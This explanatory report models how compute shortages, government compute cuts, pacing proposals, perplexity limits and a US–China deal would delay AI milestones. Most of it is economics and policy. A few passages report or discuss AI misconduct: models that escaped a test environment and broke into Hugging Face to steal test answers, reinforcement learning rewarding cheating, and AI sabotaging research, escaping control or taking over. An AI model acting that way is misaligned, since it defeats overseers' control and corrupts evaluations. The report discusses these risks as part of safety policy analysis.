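Effective compute grows at the rate $g_C + g_S$. If a company expands its training and its experiments at the same rate $g$, the time horizon grows at the rate

$$g_H = \gamma \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

Here $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Since $g_H$ and $g$ have both been steady, $\gamma$ must have been steady too. If $\gamma$ stays steady, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

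Compute affects this result in two ways, through training and through the experiments that improve software. Whitfill and colleagues put $\lambda/\beta$ at about 0.95 for OpenAI. At that value, time horizons would grow only 26% more slowly if training compute grew half as fast but experiments kept expanding as before.

Going from four-hour tasks to tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, takes about 5.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes 38 months. If compute growth halves at the start, each doubling takes 14 months and the same progress takes 75 months, just over three years longer.

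### A test on two families of models

If $\gamma$ is constant, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales should form a straight line for models trained with the same software. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose members differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. In this data, ten times the effective compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

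The line flattened for the largest models. One likely reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same data, so the largest version got less out of its compute. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%, but some flattening remained.

This is modest support. Most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and METR's direct measurements of Llama were less careful than usual. Both families also date from 2024, before reasoning models became common. More importantly, the test covers only the first equation, so it provides no evidence on whether experiments or researchers limit software progress, which is the more disputed part of the model.

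### Delays of four to seven years

To get dates from the model, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that forecast, compute grows at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI that succeeds at one-month tasks 50% of the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

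A compute slowdown delays harder milestones more, because more of the progress toward them happens after it begins. Suppose AI's time horizon doubles every 7 months until the end of 2028 and every 14 months after that. A milestone two doublings past that point arrives 14 months late, and one eight doublings past it arrives 56 months late. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% also lengthens the delay, because a model's time horizon is shorter at 80% and more doublings therefore remain when the slowdown begins.

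The delays would be longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed each extra unit of compute to bring a smaller gain, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven. If returns increased with scale instead, the delays would be shorter than in the main forecast.

### Whether AI researchers could make up for missing chips

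The second equation has no term for labor. Adding one for human researchers hardly changes the result, because companies tend to hire and buy chips at the same time. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that even if OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year while compute growth halved, time horizons would grow about 45% more slowly, instead of 50%.

Adding AI researchers could change it much more, since they can grow in number and skill far faster than a human workforce can. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model would stop working once a software-only intelligence explosion began.

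How much AI labor could do with a fixed supply of chips depends on how easily labor substitutes for experiments. Economists often describe this with a formula like

$$\text{rate of software progress} \propto \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $L$ is labor and a lower $\rho$ means that the two are harder to substitute. Let $K$ and $L$ both start at 1. If $\rho$ is −1, even unlimited labor can only double the rate of progress, because researchers end up waiting for experiments. If $\rho$ is −0.2, unlimited labor can raise it 32-fold. As $\rho$ approaches 0, the ceiling disappears and the formula turns into the one that Cotra used for Anthropic.

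Nobody has measured $\rho$ well. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's view that labor and equipment are hard to substitute for each other in much of the economy, which gives some reason to expect the same in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate $\rho$ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, but two reasonable versions of their model gave conflicting results.

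Even without a ceiling, AI that improves its own software has to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If AI labor grows in step with software efficiency and the number of chips is fixed, progress accelerates only if $\lambda/\beta$ times labor's share of research is greater than 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give compute about two thirds of the weight and labor one third. The product is then about 0.3, far too low for an explosion, but this assumes that software efficiency has been growing about threefold a year. If it has been growing tenfold, as Epoch AI guesses, and labor gets two thirds of the weight, the product is about 1.5. The available data therefore don't show whether an explosion is possible.

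Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* accepts that limited compute would slow such an explosion but argues that companies could plausibly find ways around the limit. One way is to get more work out of each chip. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while the computing power of the chips grew only 2.6-fold. A company could therefore add a lot of AI labor in a year when it bought few chips, although it would still have to divide its chips between agents and experiments.

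The strongest evidence against leaving labor out comes from METR, which attributed most of a recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress to AI rather than to faster growth in training compute. If METR is right, the paper's delays are too long for a company whose AI can do much of the research.

### What time horizons did in 2026

Time horizons have grown faster than the seven-month trend that Whitfill and colleagues started from. In January, METR (2026) recalculated the trend with more tasks and found a doubling time of 6.5 months since 2019, but only 4.3 months since 2023. The next month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% time horizon METR put at about 12 hours. Extending the seven-month trend from GPT-5 gives only about four hours for that date. Cotra predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March thought this was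 much too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

Going from 12-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month requires 3.8 doublings. Even if the growth rate had halved immediately, so that each doubling took 14 months, AI would reach one-month tasks in mid-2030. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but starting from 5.3 hours still gives late 2031. The paper's forecast of 2033 now looks too late for tasks like METR's.

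The faster growth also fits the model poorly, because the model can explain it only by faster growth in compute. Epoch AI's figures show no such change, with training compute for leading models growing about fivefold a year since 2020. A better explanation may be reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from its successes. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. If reinforcement learning brought a one-time gain, it moved the dates earlier, but later growth could still rise and fall with compute. If AI labor caused the acceleration instead, the link to compute is weaker than the paper assumes.

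AI may have progressed less on work that is harder to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new METR results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

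Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons in real research are far shorter than METR's results suggest. Naam compared an extrapolation of those results with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. For September 2026, the extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours directly. Naam also acknowledges the objections that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies.

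If Naam's figure of 12 minutes is closer to what matters, a shortage of compute would cause a longer delay. Going from 12 minutes to a working month takes 9.7 doublings, which would be complete in spring 2032 if each took seven months and in early 2038 if each took 14. The delay would be almost six years, compared with a little over two years for a model that starts at 12 hours.

### Longer waits for larger investments

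Spending on compute can't keep growing at its current pace for long, but it is unclear when growth will slow and how sharply. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At fourfold growth, Anthropic's spending, now about $40 billion a year, would exceed the current annual output of the world economy in less than six years.

In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI argues that the slowdown will begin well before money runs out. As AI companies grow, they can no longer get compute by renting it or ordering chips. They have to wait for someone to build data centers, power plants and eventually chip factories:

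| What the company has to wait for | Investment in compute | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

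The wait grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in investment. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They pay for one stage, see whether the resulting models earn money, and then decide on the next, so a longer wait delays every later decision. If OpenAI's growth up to mid-2025 continued, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2030. Epoch AI's adjustment for longer waits moves that to about 2035. A company can postpone the effect on its largest training runs for a year or two by giving them a bigger share of its chips, but that leaves fewer chips for experiments.

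Some companies have built much faster than the table suggests. xAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days. Developers can also apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could push projects through. Epoch AI concedes that the effect might be half as large as it estimates. But some of the largest projects take years. When Epoch AI wrote the article, Meta expected to finish its Hyperion data center in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after starting.

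### Tighter financing, delayed data centers and political opposition

On November 13, 2026, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of worldwide spending on AI chips, 11 days after publishing its previous forecast. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) attributes the cut to slower revenue growth at AI companies, tighter financing, and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of US data center capacity. That is enough power for about five data centers the size of the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion.

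SemiAnalysis left its AI accelerator forecast for 2026 almost unchanged but lowered its forecast for 2027 by 19%, to $627 billion, and for 2029 by 41%, to $796 billion (456X Semi-AI, 2026, *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*). Most of the reduction comes from lower prices, so the amount of computing power companies buy should fall by much less than their spending.

Even so, the new forecast implies a sharp slowdown, with spending growing only about 14% a year between 2027 and 2030. If chip performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49-fold a year, the computing power bought each year will grow about 1.7-fold annually, compared with 2.5-fold now. On a logarithmic scale, growth falls by about 40%, and under the rule in the compute-slowdown paper, a seven-month doubling time becomes 12 months. The slowdown would be milder if chip prices fell faster.

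Political opposition seems to be a smaller constraint than money so far, since 456X Semi-AI's summary ranks revenue and financing ahead of the US midterm elections as causes of the cut. When a town or state votes against a data center, the supply of chips doesn't shrink, and the developer can try to build elsewhere. But finding another site with enough electricity adds to a wait that is already two or three years long. If many places refused at once, companies could end up with chips they had nowhere to run.

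### Compute was still growing fast at the end of 2026

Sales of AI chips are still growing fast. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the Google-designed chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Strong demand helps AI companies raise money but also gives them a reason to use chips to serve customers instead of doing research.

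Growth has slowed from its peak, however. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Some data suggest a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says this is not statistically significant and may only reflect customers waiting for Nvidia's next chips. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* calculates that the total stock of computing power has grown faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

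On a logarithmic scale, the drop from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth is almost exactly a halving, yet growth in time horizons sped up over the same period. This doesn't refute the compute-slowdown paper, because that paper concerns a leading company's research compute rather than all the world's chips. Leading companies kept up their growth partly by taking a larger share of the total. That share can't rise indefinitely, and once it stops rising, their compute can grow no faster than the industry's.

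A shortage would have a limited effect on the earliest forecasts, because companies have already ordered most of the chips they will use in 2027. Even the reduced SemiAnalysis forecast has the industry spending $627 billion that year. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027, a shortage of money that begins now will mostly come too late to prevent it. It could still slow later progress, because AIs doing research also need chips. A shortage could change forecasts for the 2030s and later much more, and any that simply extend the growth in compute since 2020 are probably too early.

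A shortage would also delay some dangers more than others. It would delay the most capable new models, and with them the risk of AI that escapes human control, but existing abilities would keep getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Part of that decline comes from better software, so a criminal who can't afford to run today's best hacking model might be able to within a year or two, even if nobody has built a better one.

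## If a government limits AI research: the effect of a tenfold cut in compute

A shortage of money or power slows the growth of compute, but a government could also take away compute that companies already use for research. According to a 2026 calculation with a modified version of the AI Futures Model, a leading company that lost nine tenths of its research compute would improve its AI about 6 times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the cut came two years before AI could fully automate coding, progress would be about 5 times slower.

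Research compute here means the compute a company uses for experiments, for running AI researchers and for the final training of new models. In the model, the company cuts all three by the same proportion, and its compute and labor then stay fixed. The baseline is a company that keeps all its chips but whose compute and labor also stop growing.

### Why the answer is neither ten nor two

A company with a tenth of the compute still has the models it has already trained, and it can keep improving them. Treating the cut as if it also erased nine tenths of past training would exaggerate its effect.

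The usual formula, $E = C \times S$, errs in the opposite direction by understating the slowdown. If $C$ is all the training compute a company has ever used, a cut barely changes it, and effective compute keeps growing nearly as fast as software improves. Under this formula, progress slows by about half or less. The error comes from applying every new algorithm to all past training, so that an idea from 2028 improves a training run that ended in 2026. A company benefits from a new algorithm only by spending compute on training with it.

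The modified model therefore adds up training as it happens. If $T$ is the compute the company spends on training per year and $S$ is its software efficiency at the time, effective compute grows by

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = T \times S$$

The pace of progress is $TS/E$, the percentage growth rate of $E$. When $T$ falls tenfold, so does the pace. The pace then partly recovers, because software keeps improving while $E$ grows slowly. The recovery ends when $E$ and $S$ grow at the same rate.

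Software also improves more slowly after the cut. As in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, its growth rate depends on research effort, here $R$, and on $\beta$, which measures how quickly improvements get harder to find:

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{R}{S^{\beta}}$$

Let $r$ be the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, and $N$ the factor by which it slows progress. Compare the two companies when they have reached the same capability $E$, and call their software efficiency $S_{full}$ and $S_{cut}$. The company with fewer chips took longer to get there and has better software. Its pace, $TS/E$, is lower because it has a tenth of the training compute, but its better software makes up for part of that:

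$$N = 10 \times \frac{S_{full}}{S_{cut}}$$

Once the recovery is over, software grows at the same pace as $E$, so $N$ is also the factor by which software growth has slowed. That growth is lower because the company makes less research effort and has already found more of the easy improvements:

$$N = r \times \left(\frac{S_{cut}}{S_{full}}\right)^{\beta}$$

The first equation gives $S_{cut}/S_{full} = 10/N$. Putting this into the second gives $N = r\,(10/N)^{\beta}$, and solving for $N$ gives

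$$N = \left(r \times 10^{\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}$$

Suppose the cut reduces research effort fourfold and $\beta$ is 1. Then $N$ is the square root of 40, or 6.3, and the company with fewer chips needs software 1.6 times as efficient to match the other. If $\beta$ were 0, improvements would never get harder to find and $N$ would equal $r$, which is 4 here. If $\beta$ were very large, better software could hardly make up for missing chips, and $N$ would approach 10.

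| Fall in research effort | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 4-fold | 4.0 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 6-fold | 6.0 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 8.4 |

Ten times the experiment compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort, according to an earlier estimate based on interviews and surveys, which corresponds to the first row. The effect of a cut should be larger once AI does the research, because there would then be fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments.

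Most of the uncertainty in the published estimate comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. The next largest source is how much software progress depends on experiments, a figure that came from polling AI researchers. The capability level at which the cut happens matters much less, and with median settings the simulated slowdown stayed between 5.2 and about 6.

### From a factor to a date

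If two milestones would otherwise be a year apart, a sixfold slowdown puts them six years apart, a delay of five years. The 80% interval for that delay is 2.5 to 7 years. An $N$-fold slowdown delays a milestone by $N - 1$ times the wait that would otherwise remain when the cut takes effect, so an early cut adds far more delay than a late one.

In August, Halstead gave a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2029. A tenfold cut in compute in January 2027 would slow progress about fivefold, which would stretch the remaining two years to ten and move that date to January 2037. If a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would otherwise arrive at the end of 2027, a cut in the middle of that year would turn a six-month wait into three years, while a cut in 2028 would come too late to delay it. A rough calculation about military strikes on AI infrastructure also found that earlier action causes a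 longer delay. Destroying 90% of the leading company's compute and attacking the supply chain would delay superintelligence by about 7.5 years if it happened early, but by only six months near the end of training.

These delays are probably too short, because the sixfold figure compares the cut with frozen compute, but the forecasts assume that companies keep buying chips. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year and that software improves tenfold. At those rates, a year of progress would take about 1.7 years if training compute were frozen and about ten years after a tenfold cut. The gap between frozen and growing compute would matter less if AI researchers made software improve much faster.

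The model also treats all of a company's training as one continuous run. But companies sometimes restart training from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the chips.

Other simplifications could make the real delay shorter. The company in the model obeys the limit, but a real one might hide chips or rent more through another firm. It might also protect its most productive experiments and cut the rest, or copy ideas from competitors, whereas the company in the model discovers every improvement itself. Researchers could move to a country without a limit or to a company too small for the law to cover. Rivals abroad would continue at full speed, so the date when someone first reaches the milestone could move much less than the date for the company under the limit.

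### A request for the tools to slow down

On July 28, 2026, employees of competing AI companies published Pacing the Frontier, the best-known call for slower AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the full text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Pacing means deliberately controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed. The employees didn't ask for a cut in compute or any immediate slowdown.

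The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 people had signed the request at launch. The number later passed 1,300. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to a count that Mowshowitz quotes, signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

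A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that experts think no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would gain ground. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. All the companies might prefer that everyone slow down, but each gains by going fast whatever the others do. A government can change that by imposing the same limit on all of them and checking that they obey.

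Critics attacked the statement from both sides. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, said it was "softpedaling" the danger. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed it, Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

The statement imposes no limits, so it doesn't change the date of any milestone by itself. But it makes a later restriction more likely, and it could shorten the time a government needs to put one into effect. With milestones this close, saving that time could matter a great deal. Under a sixfold slowdown, starting the restriction two months sooner delays a milestone by another ten months.

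### Voluntary commitments and a proposed ban

In a letter the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework.

The White House chose a looser arrangement, an accord of voluntary safety commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An administration that offers those terms seems unlikely to order a tenfold cut in compute soon, although it suspended access to two Anthropic models without warning in June.

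Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter bill that month, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The bill has not become law. How much it covers would depend on those traits, and a broad list could include AI that people already use, as the article's title suggests.

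If companies obeyed such a ban, the sixfold estimate would not apply, because their progress toward superintelligence would stop for as long as the law lasted. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. That ban might still allow human-led research, so it would do more to prevent a sudden acceleration after the next few models than to delay those models.

### A domestic plan, and the year it might buy

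A week after the employees' statement, the group behind *AI 2027* worked out how the US could limit its own companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes four options, which it calls tentative:

| Option | What the government would limit | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Any improvement in the most capable models | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
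| Compute minimums | The share of compute left for making AI more capable | Most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak |
| Older models only | The AI that companies may use for AI research, for example only models at least nine months old | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk cap | The estimated chance of an existential catastrophe | Assessors could be biased or give in to pressure |

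The compute minimums come closest to the tenfold cut. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes the safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the effective share is 10%. For a company that now uses half its compute to develop better AI, that is a fivefold cut. If $\beta$ is 1 and the fall in research effort is reduced from 4-fold to 2.6-fold to match the smaller cut in compute, progress would be about 3.6 times slower.

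Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable, since many projects do both. The plan avoids this problem by requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety compute to get ahead would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. The plan would start with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it.

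The rule on serving customers also has a loophole. A company could sell computing time to an outside firm, have that firm generate training data with the company's own model, and buy the data back. To close it, the plan would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Enforcement would rely on whistleblowers and on auditors with as much access as a senior employee.

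Requiring researchers to use older models would affect the dangers differently than cutting compute would. The public would probably get each model before its developer could use it in research, which would give society more time to react. The rule would also delay the point at which an AI is capable enough to sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. It would have little effect unless AI speeds up research a lot, so people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming have less reason to oppose it.

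The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly. In its example, if nobody slows AI down, it goes from automating coding to beating top experts at nearly everything in 1.5 years, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Good regulation might reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. With three leading companies, the group says, each could then run a risk of roughly 1% a month. At that rate, the combined risk would reach 40% after about 17 months and about 60% after 30, so a slower transition would need a lower monthly limit. These probabilities are guesses, and a transition with a 40% chance of takeover would still be very dangerous.

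Competition with China limits how long the US could sustain such a cut. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at 4–8 months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. It concludes that a domestic slowdown can gain "at most a year or so" unless China also holds back.

This is far less than the five years the tenfold cut adds to a one-year wait. Suppose the lead is six months and China, with no new American models to learn from, progresses at half the normal American pace. China would catch up in a year if American companies stopped completely, or in a year and a half if they continued at a sixth of their normal pace. After that, the US would have to choose between speeding up and falling behind, even if the limit was working as intended.

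Slowing down could also help protect the American lead over China. American companies can't yet keep their models safe from a foreign intelligence service, so if they race ahead, China might steal the same systems almost immediately. If they used the extra time to improve their security, they might end up with a larger lead when it mattered most, but the plan's compute rules don't require them to improve it.

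The group is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile by the time AI fully automates coding. Its members disagree about whether to impose them today, but they all support trying milder versions now.

### Perplexity as a limit on capability

OpenAI has proposed limiting what models can do rather than how much compute companies use. On November 22, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree not to cross certain levels of perplexity until they meet specific safety goals. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. It comes from the model's loss $L$, which is calculated from the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to each correct next fragment of a text with $n$ fragments:

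$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. The probability the models assigned to a typical correct fragment therefore rose from 37% to 47%. OpenAI measures the loss on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of training.

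Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each limit. But in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

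One clear advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute limit is that better software doesn't weaken it. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, a training run a year from now can match today's result with a tenth of the compute. A perplexity limit would still hold, because it applies to the result of the first stage of training, however a company achieves it.

Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that companies then use to improve it. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity scores differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A perplexity limit set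 just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed almost all of the progress between those two models.

The best estimate of how much such a limit would slow AI comes from open-weight reasoning models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that models with the same perplexity became more capable over time, at 52% of the pace of the best open models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). By that measure, a limit would slow progress by a factor of about 1.9 at most, compared with 6 for the tenfold cut in compute. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to leading closed models. The real slowdown might be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve the first stage would put more effort into the second.

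Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks a limit based on it has serious drawbacks. He warns that companies that could no longer improve the first stage would expand reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". That is plausible, because reinforcement learning can reward any behavior that scores well, including cheating, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so to score well on a test. A badly designed limit could therefore slow AI somewhat and still make it more dangerous.

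Kaplan also points out that each company tests on its own code, so nobody can compare the scores. Even on identical text, the score depends on how a model divides it into fragments. If a company switched to longer fragments and so had 10% fewer of them, a model that predicted the whole text equally well would have a loss per fragment of 0.84 instead of 0.76, and would look less capable. A shared test scored per character would fix this. But a company could still leave computer code out of the first stage of training and teach it in the second, after the measurement, so that its model would look weak on a coding test when measured. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan raises the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which OpenAI's essays don't mention.

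### The benefits people would have to wait for

If a tenfold cut turned one year of progress into six, people would also wait five years longer for the benefits of the next models. The Institute for Progress (IFP) warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth and cures for diseases. The size of the loss depends on what happens to the compute that companies can no longer use for research. If they use it to serve customers, as the AI Futures Project suggests, existing AI becomes cheaper and more widely available. Some benefits would then arrive sooner, but so would some harm, because criminals can use cheaper AI too.

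The Institute for Progress prefers a limit that applies only if AI research becomes dangerous. The government would specify in advance which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and how much of that research is too much. When a company crossed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to safety work, new applications or serving customers. Below the threshold, nothing would change, and AI could still improve much faster than it does today. This version would mainly prevent an extreme acceleration, and it might not delay any milestone compared with the current pace.

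The think tank also argues that having no plan could be worse. After a serious accident, voters might demand a ban on new data centers, which would stop useful applications as well as risky research.

A threshold works only if someone notices in time that a company has crossed it. The AI Futures Project sees a similar problem with waiting to slow down until AI can fully automate coding, because companies may already have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees that it can. METR needed eleven weeks and Anthropic's cooperation to estimate how much research at the company had sped up. If the AI Futures Project's 2027 dates are right, that is a large part of the time a government would have to act.

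## If the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence

The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States slowed down alone, it would gain about a year at most before China caught up. In July 2026 the group published a scenario in which the two countries slow down together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without their deal. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the deal, called Plan A, as "a recommendation, not a prediction". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries act as the authors think they would in reality, which includes cheating when it benefits them.

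### How Plan A would work

Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* recounts a scenario in which AI dominates the 2028 US presidential election and the US acts on a plan in 2029. China agrees to delay superintelligence because it shares some American fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Neither government trusts the other, so each must be able to check what the other is doing.

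Both countries begin by declaring where their AI chips are. Most chips sit in data centers that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, which makes them hard to hide. Inspectors trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. By one estimate, this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. New chips are easier to track because only a few factories make them.

Once the two countries agree to a delay, companies stop training new models while the governments negotiate, but they can keep running existing ones. The chips move to licensed data centers, where auditors from the other country install and inspect monitoring equipment, which would take one or two years to develop. In their summary of an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) put the equipment's initial cost at less than $10 billion and say it would add 0.1–1% to the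 cost of each new data center.

When training resumes, companies must publish their research. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, another version of the interview summary, lists model designs, training methods and alignment techniques among the required disclosures. Data centers that serve customers stay private. Publication should make dangerous practices easier to spot and give companies less reason to invest in new algorithms, since competitors could copy them. But according to a comment on AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the authors has conceded that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulators.

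From the early 2030s, the two governments raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, and companies reach it mainly by using more chips. In the mid-2030s, the governments hold the ceiling at AI that matches the best human experts. Companies run enormous numbers of these AIs and assign many of them to alignment research. The AIs stay in data centers with network connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Development continues to superintelligence only around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned.

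To deter cheating, each country builds its new data centers where its rival can easily destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending them encrypted permission. If the deal collapses, both countries lose the computing power they have added since it began. The name for this arrangement, Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, comes from the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

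Plan A delays superintelligence much more than it delays machines that can do most human work. In the story, only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036–37, and the economy roughly doubles every year. The government pays everyone a dividend from the proceeds.

### The odds of a deal, and when it would have to start

The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does happen, and compares those odds to Russian roulette. He still prefers the plan to the alternatives, because he thinks that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on people.

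With odds that low, the possibility of a deal should change an overall forecast only modestly. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance of superintelligence by 2035 without a deal and no chance with one. A 5% chance of a deal lowers the overall figure to 76%, and a 20% chance lowers it to 64%.

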